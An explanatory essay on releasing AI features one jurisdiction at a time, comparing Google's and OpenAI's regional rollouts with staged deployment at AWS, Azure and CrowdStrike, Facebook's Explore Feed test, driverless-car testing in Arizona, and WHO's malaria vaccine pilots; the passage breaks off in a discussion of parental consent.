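# Releasing AI features one jurisdiction at a time as a safety practice

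## What does releasing an AI feature one jurisdiction at a time involve?

A staged rollout releases a product in steps, with a chance to stop or change it between steps. AI companies often stage their rollouts by jurisdiction (a territory with its own laws and authorities, such as a country, the European Union or a US state). A new feature appears first in one or a few jurisdictions and reaches the others weeks or months later, or not at all. In November 2025 OpenAI tested group conversations in ChatGPT in four markets around the Pacific before offering them to everyone. During 2026 Google extended its errand-running agent from the United States to most of the world, but the agent had still not reached Europe by early December.

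When a company releases a feature in one jurisdiction first, a fault affects fewer people, and the company can fix or withdraw the feature before releasing it elsewhere. How much this reduces harm depends on what the company monitors in the first jurisdiction and whether it is willing to delay the next release. It also helps to know why the company chose the order, because many of the usual reasons are unrelated to harm.

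### Four ways to divide a rollout

A company that releases a feature in stages has to decide what to expand at each stage. In a canary release, it sends a change to a small share of machines or users, often picked at random, and checks for problems before increasing the share. Random selection makes the early group resemble everyone else, so if crashes or complaints rise in that group, the change is the likely cause. But the early users may be in many countries, and the company then has to comply with the law in all of them from the first day.

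With vetting, by contrast, the company picks early users for who they are and what they intend to do. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (2026), published by the research organisation Center for the Governance of AI (GovAI), gives three examples from early 2026: GPT 5.5 Cyber, Claude Mythos and GPT Rosalind, all released to selected organisations under "trusted-access" programmes. Vetting keeps a dangerous capability away from most people who might misuse it, but how vetted professionals use a product is a poor guide to how the public will use it.

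A company can also release a weaker version of a system before a stronger one, or release it place by place. The users in a first region include careful, careless and malicious people, all living under the same law. They share languages, habits and institutions that users elsewhere lack, so they don't represent users worldwide. In practice, companies combine these approaches. According to Google's *Meet Tasks in Gemini*, the free version of its agent was released to people aged 18 and over in six countries, while paying subscribers could use it in a separate list of places.

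Staged release entered AI with GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019 and released in stages by size. OpenAI feared that people would use the model to write fake news, impersonate others in email or mass-produce abusive posts, so it first published only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training). Versions with 355 million and 774 million parameters followed in May and August, and the full version, with 1.5 billion, came out nine months after the first. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes what OpenAI did between releases. Four outside institutions studied misuse, detection and bias, while OpenAI monitored online forums with a history of spreading disinformation. It saw people discussing misuse, though less by mid-May,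 and found no direct misuse in the forums it could access. This evidence covered amateurs better than professionals because, as the report acknowledges, state-backed groups are much harder to observe.

Solaiman later put GPT-2 on a wider scale. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, distinguishes six levels of access to an AI system:

- fully closed, with no access outside the developer;
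- gradual or staged release, as with GPT-2;
- hosted access, where the developer runs the model and people use it through a simple interface such as a web page;
- access through a programming interface, which lets outsiders build on the model and lets the developer track what they do;
- downloadable, where users get the model itself but not, for instance, its training data;
- fully open, with every component published.

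More open releases are easier for outsiders to scrutinize but harder to control. Developers can also fail to keep the stages of a release separate. Stability AI meant to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing the model's weights, the file of parameters that lets anyone run it, but the weights leaked after 12 days.

None of the six levels is geographic, and neither is any measure in a later catalogue of safety measures, *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, by Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024). Under model release, they list gradually widening hosted access from a small group, withholding weights until a trial behind an interface has gone well, restricting a model to set uses, and requiring downloaders to accept terms. They argue for widening access gradually because, while few customers depend on a model, its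 developer can update or shut down every running copy with little disruption, and an undetected flaw does less damage. The same argument applies to releasing by country with little change. Two works are too few to establish a history, but they suggest that people writing about AI safety have mostly asked who should get a system and in what form, and that the practice of releasing country by country developed elsewhere, in legal departments and sales plans.

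### How a company keeps a feature to chosen places

Region gating uses technical and contractual measures to limit a feature to users in chosen places. A company rarely knows for certain where a user lives, so it relies on signs that can conflict. For example, a Canadian on holiday in Lisbon may connect from a Portuguese network address but have a Canadian bank card and phone number.

The quickest way to check a user's location is by network address. Every request to a server includes the address where the reply should be sent. Internet registries hand out these addresses in blocks, and commercial databases record the country where each block is used, so the server can look up the address and refuse the request almost at once. The address shows where the connection enters the public internet, which for somebody using a virtual private network is the location of the network operator's machine.

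Account details can also indicate a user's country, and they change more slowly. Users state a country when they sign up, or the company infers one from past use, and engineers can then switch a feature on for every account assigned to that country. App stores also assign each customer a country and show only the apps that a developer has released there. The first digits of a payment card identify the bank that issued it, which usually indicates a country. A phone number has a country code, and the company can check that the user holds the number by sending a message to it.

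Identity checks are stricter. The user photographs a passport or driving licence, and the company or a contractor reads the nationality or address from it. These checks are slow and intrusive, and they require the company to handle documents that are attractive to thieves.

Anyone can download and run a model with open weights, so the developer can restrict its use by place only through a licence that withholds permission from people or firms in certain places. Gipiškis and colleagues observe that such terms often do little to stop unauthorised use. A hosted service is easier to control because the developer can revoke access. Solaiman notes that people still share passwords and screens, but argues that imperfect restrictions are still a barrier.

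Google uses several of these signs at once. It sells its AI Ultra subscription only in listed countries. *Gemini's $19.99 task mode goes free in 6 countries* (Rijo, 2026) describes the conditions on the features Google added in November. Instructing the agent by text message requires a US phone number with an eligible carrier. The agent can phone businesses in the United States, but not for users in Indiana, Louisiana, Minnesota, Montana or Nebraska. Google has to apply that last rule by state, and a phone number is weak evidence of which state a user is in because Americans commonly keep their numbers when they move.

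### Gemini Spark and Tasks in 2026

The product behind those rules began as Gemini Spark, an AI agent, or a system that uses software tools to carry out tasks as well as answering questions. *Google adds three features to its AI plans* (Constantin, 2026) describes it using the Chrome browser, saved passwords and logged-in accounts to schedule viewings or start booking a flight, with a person approving any payment. An agent with that much access can waste money or expose private data if it makes a mistake, so there is a good case for introducing it in stages.

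Google first gave Spark to US subscribers on its Ultra plan, the technology site Thurrott reported. Google's change log, *What's new for Gemini Spark* (2026), records the next two steps. On 17 June Spark began to reach every place where Gemini's apps work, with ten exceptions: Australia, Canada, the European Economic Area (EEA, the EU with Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), Hong Kong, India, Japan, Nigeria, South Korea, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. On 14 July Google lifted six of these exceptions and added all of Gemini's languages. The EEA, Nigeria, Switzerland and the UK, 33 countries in total, remained excluded. Thurrott reported that Spark reached paying subscribers in more than 160 further countries later that month. On 31 July Google described Spark as "available worldwide" in a bulletin, *Find out what's new in the Gemini app in July's Gemini Drop* (2026), with a footnote listing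 the four exclusions.

Google did not explain them, and in September Constantin could find no stated reason. Constantin also pointed out that Europeans were paying the same prices for plans whose main attraction they could not use. Apple also withheld its rebuilt Siri assistant from the EU, but it had given a reason, blaming an EU demand that rival assistants get equal access to its system.

By the autumn Spark had become Tasks, a mode of the ordinary Gemini app. On 17 November Woodward (2026), the Google vice-president in charge of the app, announced in *Put Gemini to work for you* that Tasks was now free in six countries (the United States, Canada, Australia, India, Japan and South Korea) and that a set of advanced features would start in the United States. In early December Tasks went to 184 more markets. Simons (2026), in *Gemini Tasks is now going global, but Europe has to wait*, reports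 Woodward as saying that new Gemini models had made this expansion possible and that Google hoped to enable Europe next. The journalist's own explanation for the European delay was privacy regulation, which Woodward's quoted remarks do not mention.

"New models" is an ambiguous reason for having waited. A new model may make fewer mistakes, which would be a safety reason. It may also cost less to run, which matters a great deal to a company about to offer an agent for free.

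Five of the six countries that got free Tasks first in November were among the ten exceptions in June, so they had waited for the paid product but were among the first to get the free one. That order is hard to explain by a fixed ranking of countries from safer to riskier. Language doesn't explain the June list either, because Australia was on it. Google also wasn't withholding every kind of agent from the UK. On 12 November, owners of certain Pixel and Galaxy phones in the UK, India and Japan got a trial version of a different Gemini feature, which operates food and ride apps inside a virtual phone, according to Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can now use food and ride apps*.

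Europe waits longer than most regions for more than one Google product. Dent (2026) reported in *Gemini in Chrome expands further to Latin America and the Middle East* that the Gemini assistant in the Chrome browser had reached nearly every region except Europe by June. When products with different risks are all delayed in the same region, the cause is probably something about the region.

### A one-week pilot in four markets

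OpenAI's trial of group chats was smaller and much quicker. On 13 November 2025, OpenAI opened the feature to users on free and paid plans in Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and Taiwan (*Introducing group chats in ChatGPT*, 2025). Users could invite up to twenty others into a shared conversation with ChatGPT. OpenAI said it expected early feedback to inform its expansion to more regions and plans. A week later, it reported that the feedback had been positive and said it was extending group chats to logged-in users worldwide.

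OpenAI did not explain in the announcement why it chose those four places. Release by place suits this feature better than release to a random share of users, because people in a random one per cent would rarely have friends who also had it. But OpenAI did not give that as its reason, and it could have found groups of friends in any country.

BGR's *ChatGPT Group Chats Now Available In Select Markets* described the pilot as "a more careful approach" than OpenAI's usual worldwide launch. It was more careful in one respect, since a glaring fault would have reached fewer people. But a week is too short to reveal harms that build slowly, such as bullying within a group, though it is long enough to show whether people like a feature and whether the software works reliably. The protections OpenAI described were part of the product and did not depend on the region: people had to accept an invitation,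 ChatGPT kept its memory of private conversations out of the group, and it reduced sensitive content for everyone if a member was under 18.

### Why companies go to one place before another

OpenAI's stated motive was learning, which is the motive closest to safety. But a company may want to learn things that are useful commercially and do nothing for safety, such as whether people enjoy planning dinners with a chatbot in the conversation. Releasing in one region first serves safety when the company looks for harm there and uses the findings to decide what to do next. If the company sets a condition in advance that the product must meet before the rollout can widen, engineers call that condition a stage gate. Neither OpenAI's announcement nor Google's log mentions one.

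Of the reasons to stagger releases, legal risk has the best evidence behind it. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a GovAI study, covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Of these, 11% reached the EU later than the United States or not at all, and 7% were late or never released in the UK. For Meta, the shares were about 26% and 15%. The researchers attribute 56 of the 68 delays and non-releases mainly to regulation, especially data protection law as it applies to training on personal data. They found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had delayed releases, but its rules for general-purpose models had been in force for only ten of the months studied. In *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (Markeviciute, 2026), co-author John Lidiard says policymakers should consider delayed access when designing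 AI rules.

These figures cover models, while Spark and group chats are features built on models. The researchers also inferred motives from public sources and call their attributions tentative, and a company may prefer to blame a regulator when its own product is late. Still, with 56 out of 68, the researchers are unlikely to have missed many delays made for safety. A delay caused by law can also protect people if the company uses the time to change how it handles their data, but that benefit comes from the law's requirements, not from launching elsewhere first.

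Language and server capacity are more mundane reasons for a staggered release. The GovAI researchers attributed nine of the 68 cases mainly to a shortage of computing power, missing language support, or a product that was not ready. Only the last of these could include safety work. Spark shows the language motive in a mild form, since US subscribers on the Pro plan got it in English on 16 July, and Google's *Introducing Gemini Spark* (2026), the Australian announcement of 29 July, also offered it in English. Capacity limits are harder to see from outside. An agent that keeps working after its user has closed the laptop uses a lot of computing power, and adding countries in batches keeps demand within what the servers can handle. Limited capacity could explain why the June list left out several large and wealthy markets, but so could a backlog of legal reviews.

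Revenue influences which subscription plans get a feature first. Spark went to Ultra subscribers in the United States, then to the cheaper Pro plan, and the free version came months later. A company that prioritizes revenue will begin where many people pay for subscriptions. As a side effect, those customers may be easier to support and to compensate when something fails.

Governments can also impose the order in which countries get access. According to the GovAI researchers, US export controls led Anthropic to pull both Fable, a widely available model, and the trusted-access version of Mythos. They think American national security concerns may now be a greater barrier to European access than European regulation. The motive may well be a kind of safety, but the government judges the danger, and the company learns nothing from the countries that keep access.

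Several of these motives can produce the same sequence of countries, so the sequence alone is weak evidence of caution. Other details of a release sometimes reveal the motive. When Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, people in the EU waited 71 days for the web app, and for part of that time no model ranked higher. But developers in the EU could use the same model through the API on the same day as Americans. Anthropic probably didn't delay the app out of worry about what Opus might do in the EU, since it gave access first to the people best equipped to build things with it.

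## What have software and driverless-car companies learned from releasing by place?

Cloud-computing companies have released software place by place for years and have published their methods in far more detail than AI companies have. They rent out computing power from data centres around the world and change the software there many times a day. Mark Russinovich, the technology chief of Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, says that change is the main cause of its reliability problems, apart from small hardware failures.

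### How Amazon and Microsoft release a change

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, groups its data centres into regions and divides each region into availability zones, which it keeps separate so that one can fail without the others failing. In 2020 it had 24 regions and 76 zones. That year, AWS engineer Clare Liguori explained in an article how AWS releases a change across these regions and zones. AWS (2021) later submitted the article to the US standards agency NIST.

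A colleague first reviews the change and checks, among other things, that AWS could undo it safely. Nobody has to approve it after that. Automated tools test it in several practice environments, then install it on the machines that serve customers. In Liguori's example, they install it in five waves of regions. Each wave begins with "one box", usually a single machine that handles at most a tenth of the requests in its region or zone, and the tools wait at least an hour before going further. They change only one zone at a time within any region.

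| Wave | Where the change goes | Minimum wait afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One region with few requests | 12 hours |
| 2 | One region with many requests | 2 to 4 hours |
| 3 | Three regions | 2 to 4 hours |
| 4 | Up to 12 regions | 2 to 4 hours |
| 5 | All remaining regions | 2 to 4 hours |

AWS first releases a software change in a quiet region because a fault there affects few customers. But those customers may never use the broken part of the software, so AWS then releases the change in a busy region, where somebody probably will. Once the change has worked in both, AWS speeds up the rollout. A typical change reaches every region in four or five business days.

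Engineers call the wait "bake time". It is needed because some faults take hours to appear, especially when few people are using the service. A team can also make the wait depend on use, for example by requiring at least 100 requests to a particular function before the change moves on. Meanwhile, the tools track error rates, delays and processor load. If any of these crosses a preset threshold, the tools restore the previous version, often before the engineer on call can look. The single machine at the start of each wave has its own thresholds, because its errors would hardly alter the figures for a whole region.

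Microsoft follows a similar sequence in Azure, but chooses its first places differently. It begins in two canary regions, which are full Azure regions that host some of Microsoft's own services, several from other companies and a few outside customers who have accepted an invitation. Engineers deliberately cause failures there to practise recovering from them. The change then enters a pilot phase with more varied hardware. Microsoft's *Validate service updates to avoid disruption to your production API Management instances* names one region for this phase, West Central US. The change then spreads to more regions. Microsoft pairs each region with another that stores backup copies of its data, and updates one before the other. Central policies set minimum waits, which developers can't shorten even if they feel sure of a change. The waits have to be long enough to include different kinds of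 use, such as office workers logging on in the morning and gamers in the evening.

These methods protect against faults that testing missed and that monitoring can detect within hours or days. They also leave a working version elsewhere, so a business that runs its website in two Azure regions can move visitors to the second when the first fails. People in the first country to get an AI feature usually have no other version to switch to.

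A cloud region also differs from a jurisdiction, since a firm in Peru can run its website on machines in Virginia. Engineers therefore choose which regions get a change first based on traffic and hardware, and they learn little about local law or language from releasing there. In an example from Microsoft (2017), an application runs in 12 regions, and the lightly used Asian ones get a change before busier ones elsewhere. That order helps limit damage, but a company that always used it would expose the same customers to new faults every time.

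### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed millions of Windows devices around the world (The Hacker News, 2024). CrowdStrike's product, Falcon, monitors computers for signs of attack. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where one error can crash the whole machine.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a miscount. In February the company had added a way of detecting certain new attacks. The feature's definition listed 21 inputs for Falcon to compare against known patterns, but the code supplied only 20. The error stayed hidden for five months because every test and early update accepted any value for the 21st input, so Falcon never read it. One of the updates on 19 July required a specific value. Falcon tried to read an input that did not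 exist, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike had run an automatic check on the update, but the check was also built on the assumption that there would be 21 inputs.

CrowdStrike concluded that it should have released such updates in stages. It now sends each one to a small group of machines, then to successively larger groups, waiting after each step. Customers can also choose when and where to install the updates. Staging would not have removed the miscount, but a crash is one of the easiest faults to detect because the affected computers stop reporting. If CrowdStrike had sent the file to a few thousand machines first, it would probably have known within minutes that something was wrong.

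Undoing the damage took much longer. CrowdStrike reported that about 99% of its Windows sensors were online again by 29 July, ten days after the update. A computer that crashes while starting up can't easily download a correction, so a rollback is a good safeguard only if it still works after the fault has occurred.

CrowdStrike describes the update as configuration data, not code, and it put new versions of its code through a much longer series of tests. AWS sends both code and configuration through its usual stages, including the settings that switch features on and off. An AI company can also alter a chatbot's behaviour considerably without releasing a new model, by rewriting the standing instructions that accompany every conversation. If it stages new models and features but sends new instructions to every country at once, it leaves a gap much like CrowdStrike's.

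CrowdStrike had a good reason to move fast, since it designed these updates to counter new attacks, and customers remain exposed until they receive them. Amazon and Microsoft make exceptions for emergencies. AWS shortens the waits for an urgent fix but still takes it through every stage, while its most senior engineers scrutinize it. Microsoft can change all of Azure at once to close an extremely critical security hole. An AI company needs a similar exception for safety fixes. If it finds that people can trick an agent into revealing passwords, it shouldn't leave the flaw open in most countries while it tests the fix in one.

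### Facebook's Explore Feed test

In October 2017 Facebook tested a change that worked as its engineers intended but still did harm. According to Global Voices' *Facebook's ‘Explore Feed’ Experiment Is Hurting Small Businesses, NGOs, and Political Groups* (2017), on 19 October Facebook split the News Feed, its main list of posts, in Sri Lanka, Bolivia, Slovakia, Serbia, Guatemala and Cambodia. Friends' posts and advertisements stayed in the News Feed. Posts by news outlets, charities, political parties and businesses moved to a separate page, the Explore Feed, even for users who followed them. These organisations had to buy advertisements to return to the main feed. In other countries the Explore Feed was optional and the News Feed did not change.

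Publishers noticed within days. Nieman Lab's *When a Facebook test moves news stories to a separate feed* (2017) collected figures from several of them. In Guatemala, traffic fell by 66% at the news site Soy502 and by 57% at the magazine Nómada, while a third outlet, Plaza Pública, got 48% fewer visits from Facebook than in a typical week. Khmerload, a Cambodian site, reached half as many people on Facebook. The BBC's *Facebook's News Feed experiment panics publishers* cites the journalist Filip Struhárik, who said Slovak publishers were getting a quarter of their usual likes, comments and shares.

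These figures measure different things, and the largest overstate some publishers' losses. A newspaper's posts can reach far fewer people on Facebook while it keeps most of its readers, who come from search engines or go straight to its website. *Slovak publishers now know better than to panic about Facebook Explore* (Terenzani, 2017) reported two weeks into the test that the audiences of Slovakia's biggest outlets had held up. Struhárik later said that his own newspaper, Denník N, had 3% fewer users in November than a year earlier and nearly 6% fewer in December (quoted in Pixel Envy's *On the Receiving End of Being De-Prioritized in Facebook’s News Feed*). Some other sites, most of them smaller, lost tens of per cent. So the test did the most damage to publishers that had few ways to find readers other than Facebook.

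The loss also mattered more in some countries than in others. In Serbia, the government dominated the media and almost all independent outlets had moved online, according to the Center for International Media Assistance. The press-freedom group Reporters Without Borders, in *Don't relegate journalism to Facebook's cellars*, complained that Facebook had neither warned the media in the six countries nor explained why it chose them. The first complaint was too sweeping, because Facebook had told Soy502 in advance. But Khmerload's chief executive, In Vichet, learned of the test from press reports two days after it began. The second complaint was fair, because when Nieman Lab asked about the choice, Facebook said nothing specific to the six countries.

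In Vichet suggested testing the change on some of the users in a country instead of all of them. That would have spared publishers most of the loss and still shown whether people liked having two feeds. But it would have shown much less about the effect on publishers, who might have attributed a small drop in readers to chance. A test on a whole country can show what happens to businesses and institutions when everyone's habits change together, but it puts them at risk, so a company should have a strong reason to want that information and a plan for collecting it. Facebook said it was evaluating whether people shared and commented more and whether they preferred the new arrangement, none of which would show that a news site was losing its readers.

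Facebook ended the test in March 2018, after more than four months. Mosseri (2018), the head of News Feed, reported in *Ending the Explore Feed Test* that people were less satisfied with the posts they saw and that the second feed hadn't helped them connect with friends and family. By the usual standard of a staged rollout, the test succeeded, since Facebook found that users disliked the idea and dropped it before it reached everyone else. Mosseri also acknowledged that the test had made important information harder to find in the six countries, a harm Facebook learned about from complaints, and said the company would change how it decides where to test.

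### Uber and Waymo in Arizona

A driverless-car company has to release by place because its cars drive on particular roads under particular laws. In December 2016, Uber began testing self-driving Volvos in California without the permit the state required. It argued that it didn't need one because a person sat in each car ready to take over. California's motor-vehicle department revoked the cars' registrations, and Uber moved them to Arizona, as Fortune (2016) reported. Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, called California's rules "over-regulation" and said, "California may not want you, but we do," according to the Associated Press's *Uber moves self-driving cars from California to Arizona* (2016). The Arizona Department of Transportation presented the lack of special permits as one of the state's attractions in its *Statement on Uber relocating self-driving vehicle testing to Arizona* (2016).

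On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, a suburb of Phoenix. The National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. Its software classified her first as a vehicle, later as an unknown object and a cyclist, and never predicted that she would cross its path. With 1.2 seconds left, it calculated that it could no longer brake in time to avoid hitting her. Uber had designed the system not to brake hard if that would only make a crash less severe, and relied on the driver to step in. The driver had been streaming a television show on her phone, and looked up about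 one second before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing factor. Uber had switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking without fully replacing it. It had also reduced the crew from two people to one, which left the remaining operator with more to do and nobody to catch a lapse. A camera inside each car recorded the operator, but Uber rarely checked whether operators were following its rules. The NTSB also considered Herzberg's decision to cross there, possibly under the influence of drugs, to be a factor.

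The agency also blamed Arizona's transport department for insufficient oversight. When Uber arrived, the state's only rule on operating the automated system was that someone, inside the car or elsewhere, should direct the car if necessary. Arizona did not review test plans before cars went on the road, and it still had no process for doing so 20 months after the crash. The NTSB recommended that Arizona require companies to explain how they would manage the risk of crashes and inattentive operators, and have a group of experts assess each application before issuing a permit. Ducey, who had welcomed Uber, suspended its tests eight days after Herzberg's death.

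Uber's move shows how a company can choose a first region for reasons that make the release more dangerous. California had asked Uber to get a permit, and Uber left for a state that didn't require one. This removed an outside check on its tests, and within 15 months Uber had also weakened several of its own checks. Testing in a few cities limited how many people the cars could hit, but it didn't make each car safer. Uber had hours of video of its operators, but nobody was watching enough of it.

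Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, also began its public service under Arizona's light rules, so those rules alone can't explain what happened at Uber. Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in suburbs of Phoenix in October 2020. The service opened to everyone in San Francisco in June 2024 and in Los Angeles that November, followed by Austin and Atlanta in 2025 and Miami in January 2026. In a new city, Waymo typically maps the streets with human drivers, then has trained drivers supervise the software, then carries its own employees in driverless cars before admitting the public. It also compares the software's performance with its record in earlier cities and looks for local peculiarities. In California, Waymo needed separate state permits for testing with a driver, testing without one and charging passengers, so the state also had to approve each step.

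Waymo's researchers compared its crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with those of human drivers in the same areas. They found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, and 85% fewer that caused a suspected serious injury or worse. The researchers work for the company, but differences that large are unlikely to come from their choice of method alone. The results apply to the places where Waymo was then driving, all of which were warm or mild. Deaths are so rare that a useful comparison of death rates would need more miles.

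Even so, careful expansion did not catch every problem. In December 2025, after five years of carrying the public in driverless cars, Waymo recalled its software because its cars had driven past school buses in Austin and Atlanta that had stopped to let children on or off. Waymo either had not found the problem in earlier cities or had not fixed it.

### Which faults in an AI feature would staging catch?

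Staging works best when a fault appears quickly and the company can detect it and undo the change. Many possible faults in an AI agent meet all three conditions. If an agent starts booking hotels for the wrong dates, cancellations and refund requests will rise within days. The company can switch the agent off from its own servers, which is easier than repairing a crashed computer. AWS recommends building such switches into software in advance, so that engineers can turn off a troublesome feature without reinstalling anything.

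Switching off an agent doesn't undo what it has already done, though. The company can refund a hotel booking, but it can't retrieve a private document that the agent emailed to a stranger. Requiring a person to approve irreversible actions beforehand protects users better than a rollback does, and limiting the first release to one country reduces only the number of people affected.

AI companies could also borrow cloud engineers' methods for deciding how long to wait between stages of a release. Microsoft's *Recommendations for safe deployment practices* suggests hours or days, which is enough for a server fault, but the AWS rule that ties the wait to use is more useful for AI. A company worried about how an agent handles payments could require a certain number of payments before adding countries, however many weeks that took. OpenAI's week of group chats in four markets may have produced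 millions of messages but very few of the conversations most likely to go wrong. The number of cases needed is a statistical question, and for rare harms a single region may never produce enough.

Slow social harms are harder to catch, because the usual measurements can make them look like success. If a chatbot gradually draws lonely people away from their friends, they will probably spend more time with it, and the feature will look popular in the company's data. Other harms fall on people who don't use the product. An assistant that summarises the news may please its users while taking readers away from the local papers it summarises, much as Facebook's test did, and the company has no data on those papers' readership.

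The publishers in Guatemala and Slovakia detected the effect of the Explore Feed within days because they knew what their traffic had been before. Before a launch, a company that wanted this kind of warning could ask newspapers, schools or consumer groups in the first region to start recording the figures they care about. These groups would also need someone at the company with the authority to stop the rollout if those figures fell.

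## What does medicine show about introducing a product in a few countries first?

Uber could test its cars in Arizona without showing the state its safety plans, but most countries don't let drug companies test products this way. Before a new vaccine is introduced in any country, thousands of people have usually received it in controlled trials, and a regulator has judged that its benefits outweigh its risks. Health authorities still sometimes introduce a vaccine in a few places first, because trials leave questions open. This went well with a malaria vaccine in three African countries and badly with a dengue vaccine in the Philippines.

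### What happens before the first country

Drug developers test a new product on people in phases. In phase 1, they give it to a few dozen volunteers, usually healthy adults, to look for dangerous reactions and find a tolerable dose. Phase 2 involves perhaps a few hundred people and gives a first idea of whether the product works. In phase 3, researchers randomly assign thousands of people to receive the product or an alternative, such as a placebo, so any large difference between the groups is probably due to the product. A regulator then examines the results and decides whether to approve the product. Monitoring continues after approval, partly through phase 4 studies, because a side effect that affects one person in 50,000 will probably not appear in a trial of 15,000.

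Most medicines reach different countries at different times because each country's regulator makes its own decision, not as a safety measure. When health authorities deliberately start in a few countries, they usually do so after approval and before general use.

The malaria vaccine RTS,S went through all these steps. The drug company GSK and its partners ran the phase 3 trial from 2009 to 2014, with about 15,000 infants and young children in seven African countries. Among children who started at 5 to 17 months old, four doses prevented 39% of malaria cases over four years, according to the World Health Organization guide *The malaria vaccine implementation programme (MVIP)* (2020). The European Medicines Agency, which also assesses some medicines meant for use outside Europe, gave a favourable opinion in 2015. Regulators in Ghana, Kenya and Malawi authorised the vaccine for pilot areas in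 2018, and vaccination began in 2019.

AI companies also test their products before release, but they generally design the tests and judge the results themselves, and in most countries no regulator has to approve a chatbot before launch. A company may therefore use the first country that gets its AI agent to learn things that a drug company would have had to find out in phase 2 or 3 trials. Users there take on more uncertainty than the children in the malaria pilots did, and there is usually no control group.

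### The malaria vaccine pilots

The phase 3 trial had produced three worrying results, known as safety signals. Among children who entered the trial at 5 to 17 months, meningitis was ten times as common in those who received the vaccine, according to Doshi (2020), *WHO’s malaria vaccine study represents a “serious breach of international ethical standards”*, a critical article in the medical journal BMJ. Cerebral malaria, which affects the brain, was also more common. Girls in the vaccine group died at about twice the rate of girls in the control group, while boys showed no such pattern.

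These differences may have been due to chance. WHO's *Full evidence report on the RTS,S/AS01 malaria vaccine* (2021) notes that the extra meningitis cases clustered at two of the 11 trial sites and didn't follow the timing of the doses. Researchers had not planned to analyse cerebral malaria or girls' deaths this way, and anyone who compares enough subgroups will find some alarming differences by chance. But that possibility offered little reassurance about a vaccine meant for millions of healthy children. WHO also didn't know whether ordinary clinics could deliver four doses, the last around a child's second birthday. In January 2016 it recommended pilots instead of general use.

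WHO chose three of the ten countries that volunteered, using criteria it had set beforehand, including a high number of malaria cases, a well-run immunisation programme and the capacity to assess safety. Neither Uber nor Facebook appears to have chosen places even partly for their ability to detect harm.

In the three countries, health officials divided the pilot regions into 158 areas of about 100,000 people each. With a statistician's help, they drew up ways to split the areas into two similar groups, and a community representative in each country picked one at random. Half the areas introduced the vaccine in 2019, and the rest waited. About 26,000 local people reported children's deaths, and study staff visited the families. Eighteen hospitals received training and equipment for testing spinal fluid, because doctors can easily confuse meningitis with cerebral malaria.

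WHO's advisers also agreed in 2019 on what would justify wider use. The data had to resolve the concerns about the three signals, and the figures for severe malaria or deaths had to be consistent with a benefit. Statisticians calculated how many cases they would need for a 90% chance of detecting each signal if it was as strong as in the trial, allowing for children in the vaccinating areas who missed their doses. They expected to have enough cases after 24 months. This stage gate depended on the number of cases, much as some of Amazon's waits depend on the number of requests.

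By April 2021, 652,673 children had received at least one dose. Asante, Mathanga and colleagues (2024), in *Feasibility, safety, and impact of the RTS,S/AS01E malaria vaccine*, found no evidence of any of the three signals. Among children old enough for the vaccine, hospitals recorded 28 cases of meningitis in the vaccinating areas and 25 in the waiting areas. With so few cases, the estimated effect ranged from a 78% reduction to a 79% increase, but even a 79% increase was far below what the trial had suggested. The vaccine's effect on deaths was similar for girls and boys. The evidence on cerebral malaria was weaker, with 52 cases against 56, and the researchers couldn't rule out a moderate increase. Hospital admissions for severe malaria fell by 32% among children old enough for three doses. WHO recommended the vaccine for wide use in October 2021.

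The evaluation continued to 46 months, mainly to measure the effect on deaths. The researchers counted deaths from every cause except injury, since many children die at home before anyone can diagnose malaria. They also needed to allow for differences between the areas that the random draw had not evened out, so they used children who were too young or too old for the vaccine as a baseline. CIDRAP's *RTS,S malaria vaccine averted 1 in 8 deaths among eligible kids*, a news report from an American infectious-disease research centre, gives the counts:

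| | Deaths among children old enough for three doses | Deaths among children outside the vaccine's age range | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccinating areas | 5,576 | 7,534 | 0.74 |
| Waiting areas | 6,152 | 7,044 | 0.87 |

If the vaccine had done nothing, the two ratios should have been about the same. Dividing the first by the second gives 0.85, or 15% fewer deaths than expected. The researchers calculated this separately for each country and then combined the results, which gave a reduction of 13%. By then 1.29 million children had received a first dose. Milligan and Fogelson (2024), in *Statistical report, RTS,S/AS01 Malaria Vaccine Pilot Evaluation (MVPE)*, put the uncertainty range at roughly 3% to 22% and again found almost no difference between girls and boys.

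If the vaccine had been given in the comparison areas too and had cut deaths there by 13%, about 800 of the 6,152 children who died in those areas would have lived. Nobody knew in 2019 how many deaths the vaccine would prevent, and doses were scarce. But the comparison areas got the vaccine only between November 2022 and March 2023, more than a year after WHO had recommended it.

### Did parents agree to take part in a study?

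Doshi reported in February 2020, while the pilots were under way, that nobody was telling parents that their children were in a study. WHO relied on "implied consent", which meant that health workers publicised the vaccination and a child's presence at the session counted as agreement. Charles Weijer, a bioethicist who led the writing of an international statement on trials that randomise whole groups, said this was no consent at all, because nobody could be sure that parents had received the information or understood it. The training material that WHO sent to the BMJ mentioned meningitis and cerebral malaria but not the deaths among girls in the trial, where 67 of 2,967 vaccinated girls had died, compared with 17 of 1,503 in the control group.

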